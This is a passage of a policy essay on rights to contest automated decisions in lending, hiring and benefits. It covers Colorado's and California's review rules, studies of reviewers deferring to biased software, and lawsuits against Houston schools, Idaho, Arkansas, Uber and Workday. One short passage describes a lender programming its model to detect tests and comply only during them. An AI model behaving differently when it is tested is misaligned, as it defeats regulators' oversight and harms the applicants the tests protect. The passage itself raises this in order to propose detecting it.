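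Colorado has the most detailed definition of human review among these laws. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which replaced a broader 2024 AI law before it took effect, applies the right when software "materially influences" a decision, and avoids the word "solely". The output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring, ranking or recommending. A score that settles a loan officer's decision meets both requirements, however carefully she considered everything else. A tool that only summarises the file for her, without a score or inference that affects the result, is not covered. This threshold is much lower than requiring the decision to draw strongly on a score.

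The procedure for a refused borrower will go like this:

1. Before using the software, the bank tells her that it does so. A prominent public notice, such as a link near the application form, is enough.
2. Within 30 days of refusing her, the bank describes the decision and the software's role in plain language. It explains her rights and how to ask for more, including the name of the system and the types and sources of personal data it used.
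3. If she asks, the bank tells her how to correct false data. It need not correct opinions, predictions or scores.
4. If she asks, the bank also gives her an opportunity for meaningful human review and reconsideration, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The bank chooses the reviewer, who must have authority to approve, change or override the decision. The act also requires her to be trained for the task, to consider the relevant primary evidence that is available, such as payslips instead of a score derived from them, and not to default to the system's output. She must have enough information to understand what the output is for, its limitations, the kinds of data that went into it and the principal factors behind it, though not the source code or other trade secrets.

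These conditions address the usual complaints about token review better than anything in Article 22, but the Colorado statute has gaps. The reviewer can be the loan officer who refused the applicant. The statute sets no deadline for the review and doesn't expressly entitle the applicant to submit new evidence, although a contract she had sent in would surely count as available. It would also be hard to prove that a reviewer had defaulted to the output, since a reviewer might uphold every refusal because the software is good.

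The act doesn't define "commercially reasonable" either. A bank could plausibly say that half an hour of a trained employee's time is reasonable for a mortgage and unreasonable for a credit card with a $500 limit. The state's attorney general must adopt rules on the review right by 1 January 2027, the day the act takes effect, and those rules may settle some of this. The attorney general is also the only enforcer and, until 2030, must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. The legislature set aside $46,190 for this work in the first year, assuming it would take two-fifths of one full-time post. Insurers that comply with a separate Colorado law on algorithms are exempt, and so are most decisions by health-care organisations other than those about jobs.

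### California's choice between opting out and appealing

California's privacy agency finished its rules on automated decision-making technology in 2025. Businesses already using the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover lending, housing, education, employment and health care. They start from a different right, the right to opt out, which lets a person tell a business beforehand not to use the technology for a significant decision about her.

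A business can avoid offering the opt-out if it instead lets people appeal to a human reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has authority to overturn the decision. The business must explain how to appeal and must let the person supply information for the reviewer to consider, which Colorado's statute doesn't spell out. Most businesses will presumably prefer appeals, since only some people appeal, whereas an opt-out means keeping a manual process running for anyone who wants it. A further exception covers hiring and admissions. An employer that uses the technology only to assess whether applicants can do the job doesn't have to offer either route, provided that the technology works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate.

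California's rules have the same problem as Europe's because they apply only to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't cover a business if the person making the decision understands the technology's output, considers the other relevant information and has the authority to decide. Many loan applicants would not benefit from the rules anyway, because California's privacy statute exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law already covers.

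| Place | When a person can ask for review | What the law says about the reviewer | How a company can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | The decision is solely automated, or the lender draws strongly on an automated score | Nothing in the article; guidelines call for authority and a thorough assessment | Have a person take a real part in the decision |
| UK | The decision has no meaningful human involvement | Nothing in the Act | The same |
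| Colorado | Software materially influenced an adverse decision | Authority, training, primary evidence, information about the system, no defaulting to it | Show that review isn't commercially reasonable |
| California | Software replaced or substantially replaced human judgement | Understanding of the output, analysis of other information, authority to overturn | Involve a person in the decision, offer an opt-out, or use a hiring exception |

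### Do reviewers notice when the software is wrong?

The experiment most relevant to a bank comes from the European Commission's research centre. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy to make simulated lending and hiring decisions with AI recommendations. Some worked with a system that discriminated and others with one designed to be fair. The professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so human oversight did not filter out the discriminatory advice.

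Wilson, Sim and colleagues found something similar in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), a study of simulated recommendations with biases modelled on those of real AI systems, including language models. The 528 participants chose between equally qualified job candidates whose names and affiliations indicated their race. With no AI, or with an unbiased one, they chose candidates of each race at about the same rate. When the AI favoured one race, they chose candidates of that race in up to 90 per cent of cases. Some followed the biased recommendations even though they thought them poor. The design may exaggerate the effect, because when candidates are equally qualified, following the AI does not mean choosing a worse one, and participants have little other basis for a decision. However, someone reviewing a borderline loan application is in much the same position.

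Faulty AI advice can mislead even trained experts. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose with advice from ChatGPT. Half the doctors received sound advice, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The first group scored 85 per cent on average and the second 73 per cent. All the doctors had the facts of each case in front of them and had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The sample is small, and the study had no untrained group, so the training may have reduced the harm from the bad advice, but it clearly didn't prevent it.

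### Overriding the wrong decisions

A reviewer can also fail by overriding the software when it is right, or by overriding it for some people and not others. The best evidence comes from American bail hearings, where judges see an algorithm's recommendation and can override it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang estimated that overrides by 90 per cent of the judges made decisions less accurate. Most of those judges would have done about as well by overriding at random. The remaining 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They appeared to use more of the relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to striking details.

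Judges may also override risk scores unevenly. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) examines a Kentucky reform that made release without cash bail the default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. Judges overrode the default more often for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. A right to human review can bring back prejudice that an organisation, such as a lender, adopted software to remove.

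The experimental evidence on this is less consistent. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands on decisions about teachers' contracts. In all three, people deferred no more to an algorithm than to a human expert who gave the same advice. In the second, with 904 participants, people followed advice more readily when it matched an ethnic stereotype. This pattern did not appear in the third, with 1,345 civil servants. The third experiment took place shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had used a discriminatory algorithm to accuse parents of benefit fraud, which may have put officials on their guard.

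### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveys 41 such policies and argues that people can't provide the oversight the policies expect of them. Green also argues that, by assuming they can, the policies make it easier for agencies to adopt tools that are flawed or that the public would otherwise reject. An agency that wants to score welfare claimants, for example, can answer criticism of the score by saying that a caseworker makes the final decision, and the caseworker takes the blame when the score does harm.

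Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show with evidence that its staff can oversee the tool as proposed. The public could then examine that case and accept or reject it before the agency went ahead.

A great deal of evidence supports the first half of this argument. The second half is harder to establish, because a survey of policies can't show that an agency would have dropped a tool if it had been unable to promise human review. But the second half does fit the structure of these laws. In the EU, the UK and California, a company doesn't have to offer review afterwards if a person was really involved in the original decision. Companies that want to avoid appeals therefore have the most to gain from involving a person, and the experiments suggest that the person may change very little.

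### Would better conditions change the result?

Defenders of human review can answer that most of these experiments tested it under poor conditions. Online participants had no stake in the outcome and little to look at apart from the recommendation. Reviewers might do much better if they were given training, time, authority and the primary evidence, as Colorado partly does.

The strongest support comes from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where software scores the risk to a child after each call and a worker decides whether to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault and sometimes needed a supervisor's approval to depart from the score.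 They had information from the call and could look up the family's records. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) studied the same hotline and calculated that following the score alone would have produced a gap of 20 per cent between the rates at which the county investigated Black and white children, compared with 9 per cent under the workers' actual decisions.

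Seeing the primary evidence is the condition with the most support, since the better bail judges also seem to have drawn on facts that the algorithm lacked. The other conditions look weaker alone. The Pakistani doctors had training, and the bail judges had legal training and full authority to override the algorithm, yet most of the judges overrode it badly. Time probably matters less than the order in which the reviewer sees things. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had 199 people make decisions with a simulated AI. Some had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, wait for the AI's answer, or ask for it. They followed wrong advice less often than people who received the advice with an explanation, though they liked the arrangement less. A bank could copy this cheaply by having the reviewer read the file and write down a provisional decision before she sees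 the score, but none of the four laws requires it.

No published experiment appears to have compared reviewers who had all of Colorado's conditions with reviewers who didn't. In nearly all of this research, participants worked through a stream of ordinary cases, while a reviewer on appeal sees a case that somebody thinks was wrongly decided, usually with an argument attached. That could make a large difference even if the reviewer is no better at the job.

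Human review on request can be worth having even when a human check on every decision is not. Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly, and its reviewers overturn 60 per cent of the wrong refusals they see and 10 per cent of the correct ones. If they check every refusal, they approve 60 loans that the bank should have made and 90 that it shouldn't. If they see only appeals, and half of the wrongly refused applicants appeal but only a tenth of the others do, they approve 30 loans that the bank should have made and 9 that it shouldn't.

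In this example, 70 of the 100 wrongly refused applicants still have no loan, 50 because they never appealed and 20 because the reviewer upheld the software's decision. Better evidence would help those 20, but the bank holds most of it and also employs the reviewer.

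## Access to evidence and an independent hearing: lessons from employment and benefits cases

A reviewer employed by the bank has reasons to agree with it. She may work with the people who chose the software, and each refusal she overturns suggests that they got it wrong. The applicant can't make up for this by arguing well, because the bank decides what evidence the applicant sees. The most demanding view of the right to contest therefore also requires that the applicant can see the evidence and test the software, and that someone the bank doesn't control hears the argument.

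Access to evidence and an independent hearing achieve little without each other. An independent judge who sees only an estimate of 86 per cent can't tell whether it is right, and will probably defer to the people who built the model. An applicant who has excellent evidence but no hearing can only hope to embarrass the bank into changing its decision. Ordinary courts provide both, and people have used them to challenge software that cut their benefits, closed their accounts or rejected their job applications.

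### Technological due process

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing with an impartial decision-maker before it stops their payments. Danielle Citron, a law professor, argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that automation had made such hearings much less useful. Programmers sometimes changed policy when they translated it into code. In Colorado, they put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system. Nobody had voted or commented on those rules, and claimants who appealed had little chance of discovering them.

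Citron wanted benefits software to keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision, so that the agency could share them with the claimant. She would also require hearing officers to explain in detail why they relied on the software, and agencies to publish and test their code.

American courts decide how much procedure the Constitution requires partly by weighing its cost against the errors it would prevent. Citron argued that courts should count everyone affected by the same software fault when they do this. Paying an expert $20,000 to examine the code seems excessive when one claimant has lost $200 a month, but it is a small expense if 5,000 others have lost the same amount, a total of $1 million a month.

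The US Constitution's guarantee of due process binds only governments, but Kaminski and Urban argue that a right to contest can be justified against private companies too, and they examine how existing procedures work. The GDPR's right to contest is vague, but the Fair Credit Billing Act, a US law on credit card errors, sets exact steps. A cardholder has 60 days to dispute a charge in writing. The card company, which has the records, must then investigate and resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, and it can't collect the disputed amount until it does.

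A procedure with exact steps can also favour the wrong side. Under American copyright law, a website that wants to avoid liability takes down a post when a copyright owner complains. If the user objects, the site restores the post after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues. By then the user has lost the audience, even if the complaint was baseless.

### Secret formulas in Houston, Idaho and Arkansas

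Houston's school district scored its teachers with a "value-added" formula, which estimates how much a teacher has improved pupils' test results. From 2011 to 2016 the scores were a significant part of teachers' evaluations, and the district could dismiss teachers over them, according to Education Week (2017). Courthouse News reported that the district had announced a goal of dismissing 85 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective. The software company SAS calculated the scores and kept the formula secret, even from the district. In 2014 the teachers' union sued on behalf of nine teachers, claiming that the district had denied them due process because they couldn't check their scores.

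In an *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, Judge Stephen Smith let the Houston teachers' procedural due process claim go to trial but rejected their other constitutional claims. The school district conceded that nobody outside SAS, the company whose formula produced the teachers' scores, could verify a score. Even known mistakes were hard to fix because the formula compared teachers with one another, so correcting one score could change the rest. Smith did not think SAS had to reveal its formula, but he held that an agency that can't use a secret formula fairly has to stop using it. The district settled that autumn and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't verify. The American Federation of Teachers, the national union, said this ended the practice in Houston because the district had no contractor willing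 or able to meet the court's standard.

The teachers got this result without proving that any score was wrong, because the lack of disclosure was itself the violation. In Idaho, the plaintiffs first obtained disclosure and then used the disclosed material as proof.

Idaho's Medicaid programme pays for adults with developmental disabilities to live at home instead of in institutions. The state used a formula to cut their budgets, in one case reducing a benchmark budget from $54,965 to $24,476. The ACLU of Idaho, which represented the plaintiffs in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, says the state called its reasons "trade secrets". In the lawsuit, which began in 2012, Judge B. Lynn Winmill found that the state's notices listed factors that might have affected a budget without saying which of them had. The court stopped the cuts and required the state to publish its formulas. Once experts could examine the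 formula, they found that the state had discarded about two-thirds of its records as unusable while building it. Winmill struck the formula down in March 2016.

Collective action also mattered. The case began with a few plaintiffs, but the court extended its order to everyone in the programme, most of whom would never have sued. That extension restored more than $16 million in assistance, according to ACLU of Idaho's *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance to adults*.

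Arkansas runs a similar programme. Until 2016, nurses there used their judgement to decide how much help each person needed. The state then adopted software that used questionnaire answers to sort people into groups, each with a fixed number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours of help a week to 32. Bradley Ledgerwood and others sued, arguing that the state had adopted the formula without properly telling the public and inviting comments, as state law requires. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order in their favour in 2017, and a trial judge permanently barred the formula in 2018. Litigation also exposed coding errors, including one that miscounted the needs of people with cerebral palsy. But the plaintiffs won because the state hadn't followed its rulemaking procedure, so they didn't need to show that anybody's hours were wrong.

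People in Idaho and Arkansas already had a right to appeal to a state hearing officer. The officer could listen to a person describe her needs but could do little about a formula that neither of them understood. An independent hearing helped only after a court had examined the formula or how the state adopted it.

### Uber and Ola drivers

European drivers got some of the same results against private companies by using data protection law. The law firm BDK Advokati's commentary, *Uber judgment*, describes how Uber closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and told them the decision was final. Three of the drivers received no details of what they had supposedly done. The first court accepted Uber's claim that two members of its risk team had investigated the drivers before the accounts were closed. The drivers' unions objected that the court had put too much of the burden of proof on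 workers, the Dutch transport site Pitane Blue reported.

The burden of proof made the difference on appeal, because the Amsterdam Court of Appeal expected Uber to show what its staff had done in each case. For three of the four drivers, Uber could not show how staff had influenced the decision or that anyone had asked for the driver's side, so the court treated those decisions as solely automated. The fourth driver lost because Uber had held an interview before closing the account, which proved that a person took part even though it didn't show how well that person had judged the case.

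The court also rejected Uber's argument that trade secrets justified withholding all information about the decisions. In the parallel case against Ola, a rival taxi app, it held that drivers must receive enough information to understand a decision or challenge it, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. The companies had complained that the drivers wanted their data to use in lawsuits, but the lower court had earlier held that this was not an abuse of the right of access (Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers*).

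People with a right to evidence can still wait a long time to get it. In October 2023 the court ordered Uber to pay a €584,000 penalty for failing to comply, according to an update from Eurofound (2023), the EU's agency for research on working conditions. A separate complaint took even longer. A French human rights group complained to the French data protection authority in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers, and the Dutch authority, which is responsible for Uber, fined the company €824,990,000 in August 2026. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the French authority's account, explains that Uber's software had suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and suspended or removed them for low ratings, with no human involvement. Uber plans to appeal, but even if it loses, the fine won't compensate the drivers for the work they missed.

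### Statistics as evidence: discrimination law and *Mobley v. Workday*

A rejected job applicant is often worse off than these drivers, since she may not know that software was involved. Discrimination law helps by letting her use results for a whole group as evidence. Under US federal law, a claim of disparate impact based on race or sex goes through three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a hiring practice screens out one group much more than another. If a tool passes 300 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women, women pass at two-thirds of the men's rate. Federal guidelines generally treat anything below four-fifths as a warning sign.
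2. The employer then has to prove that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business.
3. If it does, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that would serve it as well and exclude fewer people.

Employers can defend against age claims more easily than race or sex claims, because they need only prove that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age. In both kinds of case, an applicant can bring a claim without knowing how the tool works. The law on race and sex also lets her challenge a whole process as one practice if nobody can separate its parts, which suits a model whose factors depend on each other. But she still needs figures about the other applicants, which the employer holds.

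Two EU rulings put secretive employers at a disadvantage in court without requiring them to disclose anything. In *Danfoss* (1989), the Court of Justice considered a pay system so opaque that employees couldn't tell what determined their wages. The Court held that if women earned less on average, the employer had to prove that the system didn't discriminate. In *Meister* (2012), it held that a rejected applicant has no right to find out whether the employer hired somebody else, but that a court may count an employer's refusal to disclose any information as evidence against it. A legislature could write similar rules for AI decisions.

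The leading American test case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software and got no offers. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers. The court ruled that Workday wasn't an employment agency but could count as the employers' agent, because they had plausibly delegated to it the job of rejecting and advancing candidates (Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026)). It dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but kept the disparate-impact claims (Labor and Employment Law Insights (2025)), which don't require Mobley to prove that anyone at Workday meant to exclude him.

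In May 2025 the court let the age claim go ahead as a nationwide collective action. It saw the use of Workday's recommendation system as a sufficiently unified policy, but stressed that the bar at this stage is low (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, 2025). Other applicants over 40 had until 7 March 2026 to join. Workday argued in January that federal age law gives job applicants no disparate-impact claim at all, and HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have taken that view. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin allowed claims under California law to proceed, despite Workday's objection that the law didn't cover people outside California applying for jobs outside the state (People of Color in Tech, *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed*, 2026). That ruling came more than three years after Mobley sued and did not decide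 whether the software discriminates.

Collective action has made the biggest difference so far. One man's hundred rejections could have many causes, but the results of thousands of applicants could reveal a pattern. Collective action works less well when the members' circumstances differ. In January 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal refused a Dutch union's request to treat Uber drivers in general as employees, in a case where some drivers had sided with Uber (Eurofound, 2026).

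### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 turns several of these lessons into rights for the about 43 million people in the EU who work through apps. Its rules on explanation and review cover decisions that software supports as well as those it makes, so a platform can't avoid them by having a person sign off on the decision. The rules protect self-employed workers as well as employees.

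- A person must take any decision to suspend or close an account, and the platform must give written reasons no later than the day it takes effect.
- The worker can ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply in writing. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two more weeks or, if it can't, pay compensation.
- Platforms must consult workers' representatives about significant changes to these systems. The representatives can bring in an expert, and the larger platforms have to pay for one.
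- Courts can order a platform to disclose relevant evidence, including confidential information, with measures to protect it.

The Directive also presumes that a worker is an employee if the platform controls the work, unless the platform proves otherwise. Platforms review their own decisions, so a worker can get an independent hearing only by suing. Still, errors seem common enough for even a platform's own review to help. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third had lost access to an account through an algorithm at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared.

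Only four member states wrote the Directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026 (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so by 1 December, and the fourth appears to be Lithuania (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft. The Czech government has a draft and expects its main provisions to apply from January 2027 (Szabová, 2026, *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*). *A window of opportunity at risk* argues that the German debate has increasingly narrowed to workers' legal status, at the expense of the rules on algorithms.

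The delay matters because people generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their own country has passed a law to implement it. Until then, a German courier has to rely on the GDPR and must therefore show that a decision was solely automated.

### A right to test the system

Nearly everyone in these cases had to sue or find a regulator before getting any evidence. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, proposes "evidentiary rights" that would start as soon as software contributes materially to an adverse decision. People could check that the company had processed their data correctly, compare their treatment with that of similar applicants, and test the software themselves. A test would work like this:

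1. Within 30 days of the decision, the applicant asks the company for access. She doesn't need a lawyer.
2. The company lets her use a test copy of the model version that decided her case. If it hasn't kept that version, the law presumes in her favour.
3. She submits up to 50 altered versions of her application. Each time she sees the score, its margin of uncertainty and where it would rank her, but none of the code or training data.
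4. If a change that shouldn't matter has a large enough effect, she can appeal to an independent adjudicator, and the company has to justify the difference.

An effect would be large enough if it reversed the result, moved the person by more than 15 percentile points, or moved someone already near the pass mark by more than 5. Three smaller effects that fit a known pattern of discrimination would also be enough. Stewart imagines Maria, a 58-year-old engineer who scores 0.42 when the pass mark is 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71.

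A similar test was central to one real case. The US employment regulator alleged that iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, had programmed its software to reject older applicants. One of them had applied again with a more recent date of birth and got an interview. The company settled for $365,000 in 2023.

Testing shows what a model responds to, so it is well suited to finding discrimination. It doesn't help the borrower who has a signed contract for a better job, because there is no box to enter it in. People will also disagree about which changes shouldn't matter. Maria's graduation year reveals her age, but an employer may say it also shows how recent her training is. Stewart leaves that argument to the adjudicator, which seems right and makes the independent hearing at least as important as the test.

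To support the proposal, Stewart reviewed 168 legal disputes over algorithms from 2012 to 2025, of which 120 had ended. People who obtained at least some evidence succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, while those who obtained none succeeded in 1 of 11. The quality of the explanation they received made no visible difference to the outcome.

These figures are much weaker than they look. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and judges may order disclosure more readily when a claim looks strong. Stewart concedes this and doesn't claim that access caused the wins. One researcher did all the coding, and counted people as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the software, which is close to having a good case. The paper also discusses the failed cases against Redfin, Macy's and LinkedIn as ones where people had evidence, but lists all three under no access. At least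 three of the other failed cases without access were brought by Uber and Lyft drivers whose contracts forced them into private arbitration, so they couldn't have gone to court whatever evidence they found. The Idaho case supports the proposal better than the totals do, because we can trace what disclosure led to.

In six lawsuits against online platforms, more evidence would not have saved the plaintiffs, because they lost even with their factual allegations taken as true. Judges disposed of the cases at the outset on that assumption, without fully examining any algorithm. Stewart presents the cases as failing despite full scrutiny of the algorithms, which is inaccurate and perhaps understates how little more evidence would have helped. Stewart also attributes the losses to Section 230, an American statute that shields websites from liability for what their users post, but it did not decide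 all six cases. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the plaintiffs had no claim under anti-terrorism law, and it sent *Gonzalez v. Google* back without ruling on Section 230.

### Trade secrets and gaming

Companies object that disclosure would reveal their methods to competitors. Courts have handled this problem for years in disputes between companies. A judge can issue a protective order that lets only the other side's lawyers and named experts see a secret, and can punish anyone who leaks it. In software cases, the experts often read the code on a computer with no internet connection. In 2021, a New Jersey appeals court ordered that the defense in a murder case be given access, under a protective order, to the code of TrueAllele, a program that had linked the defendant to DNA evidence. Federal judges can also appoint a neutral expert, who could check a formula and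 report on it without showing it to the applicant. The EU's Court of Justice gave courts and regulators a similar role in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

These tools address the objection about secrecy but not the one about expense. No applicant will pay an expert to dispute a decision about a credit card with a $500 limit. Citron's argument about shared faults helps with expense, since one report on a model could serve everyone it has scored. Stewart's tests would be cheaper still because they don't require access to the model's internals.

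The other worry is that people who can test a model will learn to cheat it. This seems manageable for loans. If a borrower discovers that another $4,000 of income would get her approved, she gains little by lying if the bank checks her payslips. Stewart's argument that 50 tests are too few to map a model is only partly true. By halving the range each time, a borrower could find an income cut-off anywhere below $128,000 to the nearest $1,000 in seven tests, so 50 tests would locate about seven such cut-offs. She would learn much less about how the factors combine. Civil rights groups have long sent matched pairs of applicants to landlords to detect discrimination, and Stewart points out that gaming never became a serious problem there.

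Fraud detection is harder, because the person asking for tests may be the fraudster and can share the results with others. Uber had a fair point about this risk. Stewart would allow only licensed representatives to test such systems, sometimes after a delay. Often it would be enough for Uber to tell a driver which trips looked fraudulent and hear the driver's explanation, without revealing how it spotted them.

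A lender could also cheat by programming its model to recognise a test and follow the rules only during it, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars in emissions laboratories. An applicant could not detect this from her 50 queries. Regulators would have to run their own unannounced tests and compare the results with the lender's real decisions.

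## Doubts about individual appeal rights: cost to business and the case for checks before use

A regulator that runs its own tests may find a fault in a lender's model before any refused applicant has the time and evidence to prove it. This raises the question of how much the law should rely on applicants. Business groups say that broad appeal rights cost too much, expose trade secrets and help fraudsters. Some academics and consumer groups object that appeals demand too much of the people least able to pursue them, and would require companies to check their software before using it on anybody.

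In 2024, Colorado enacted both individual appeal rights and checks before use. In 2026, after two years of political and legal pressure, it repealed the checks and kept the appeal rights.

### Colorado's two laws

Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 24-205 on 17 May 2024 but urged legislators to amend it before it took effect, according to *Colorado’s Landmark AI Legislation Would Create Significant Compliance Burden for Employers* (Ray, Argento and colleagues, 2024). The law required companies to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Under *Senate Bill 24-205* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024), most deployers had to complete an impact assessment of each high-risk system every year, and again within 90 days of a substantial change. They had to describe the system's purpose and data, say how they measured its performance, and analyse any known or foreseeable risk of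 discrimination. The attorney general, but not the public, could demand to see the assessment. A company that found its system had discriminated had 90 days to tell the attorney general.

None of this took effect. The duties were due to start in February 2026, but legislators postponed them to 30 June. In December 2025, Executive Order 14365 directed the US Justice Department to set up an AI litigation task force and cited Colorado's law as an example of excessive state regulation. On 9 April 2026, xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued to block the law. The Justice Department asked to join the case on 24 April, its first challenge to a state AI law. Three days later, the court stayed enforcement at the joint request of xAI and Colorado's attorney general. National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026) suggests the lawsuit helped produce the narrower replacement, which Polis signed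 on 14 May.

xAI argued that designing a model is protected speech, and that the law would force it to build Colorado's view of fairness into its product. The legislature removed the duty before the court had ruled on that argument. Whatever its merits, it had little to do with appeals, which leave the model as it is.

| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Reasonable care to prevent it | No new duty, but older discrimination laws still apply |
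| Checks by deployers | Risk programme, impact assessments, yearly reviews | None |
| What a refused person learns | The principal reasons | A description of the decision and the software's role |
| Human review | If technically feasible | To the extent commercially reasonable |
| Deployers with fewer than 50 staff | Could skip most checks on certain conditions, but not appeals | No exemption |
| Chance to fix a violation | A defence for companies that found and fixed it and followed a recognised risk framework | Usually 60 days after a warning, until 2030 |
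| Enforcement | Attorney general alone | Attorney general alone |

Each violation of the new act can cost a company up to $20,000. The attorney general can skip the 60 days allowed for fixing violations if the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. From January 2028, the attorney general's office must report every year on the cases it has brought and the companies it has given time to fix violations.

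A refused applicant can't sue under the act but can still sue for discrimination. Venable's *Colorado's New AI Law* notes that employers still face disparate-impact claims. The Colorado General Assembly also voided contract terms that would let a developer or deployer pass its own liability for discrimination to the other. Besides the insurers and health-care organisations already mentioned, the act excludes advertising, content moderation and cybersecurity.

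### What compliance would cost

The most detailed estimate comes from a think tank, the Common Sense Institute (2025), which calculated that the 2024 law would result in about 40,000 fewer jobs in 2030 across finance, housing, health care, education, insurance and legal services. It assumed that the law would raise production costs in those sectors by 1 per cent and used an economic model to calculate the effect on jobs. It chose 1 per cent partly because it had little data. The result may be a fair estimate of the effect of a 1 per cent rise, but it is not evidence that costs would rise by that much.

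Its figure for the technology sector is weaker still. The institute started from a study that found the average venture capital deal in the EU raised 39.6 per cent less after the GDPR. It applied that drop to venture capital in Colorado and projected 764 fewer jobs in 2030. It then cut the whole technology sector's contribution to growth by about the same percentage, which gave 30,359 fewer jobs and $5.5 billion in lost output. The European finding doesn't support that second step, because smaller deals don't imply a similar fall in everything the industry produces. The Colorado Sun opinion article *Colorado’s AI-regulation missteps offer lessons for state and federal lawmakers* (2026) was still citing figures of that size a month after the law's repeal.

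A lower estimate by the institute looks more believable. The institute assumed that the law would raise employers' spending on personnel technology by 5 to 10 per cent, or $49.7 million to $99.4 million across the state, which is $12 to $24 per employee on the averages it used. This is also a guess, and like the others it doesn't separate the cost of appeals from the cost of assessments. The institute generally left out any benefit to consumers.

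The cost to the state did fall sharply. Complete Colorado (2025), in an opinion piece, put the 2024 law's cost to taxpayers at $5 million, an estimate the state budget director had since raised to $6 million. The new act's first-year budget is the $46,190 mentioned earlier, although the two sums may not cover the same period or agencies.

Nobody has published a comparable estimate for the new act. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, complained in October that the attorney general had drafted rules without an estimate (Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). Anyone could have requested a cost-benefit analysis, but only within five days of the draft's official publication, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

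The Chamber's earlier letter is more useful because it addresses specific duties. The August draft would have required companies to finish a review within 45 days and, where possible, put the refusal on hold until then. The reviewer could not be a subordinate of the person who made the decision or use automated decision-making software for the review. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, objects that a small firm may have no such reviewer, and that an applicant could keep a refusal on hold by repeatedly sending new documents.

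Both are fair points, and a limit on repeat requests would meet the second. The small-firm problem is more serious in Colorado than in California, whose rules exempt companies with revenue below about $28 million unless they handle or sell a lot of personal data. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that Colorado's act has no such threshold and also covers non-profits. A hold would be little burden to a lender, because the applicant still has no loan, but it could stop an employer from filling a job for six weeks.

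The Chamber is less convincing when it says the statute requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override. The statute also requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence and not to default to the software's output, and these two requirements are the expensive ones.

### Secrets, fraud and accuracy

Colorado's draft rules would let a person who was refused see the score the software gave her. Crenshaw warns that people could use disclosed scores to reverse-engineer a model. One score reveals very little, though thousands of pooled scores might reveal more. Federal law already makes lenders disclose a credit bureau score if it counted towards a refusal, and this has not put the credit scoring industry out of business.

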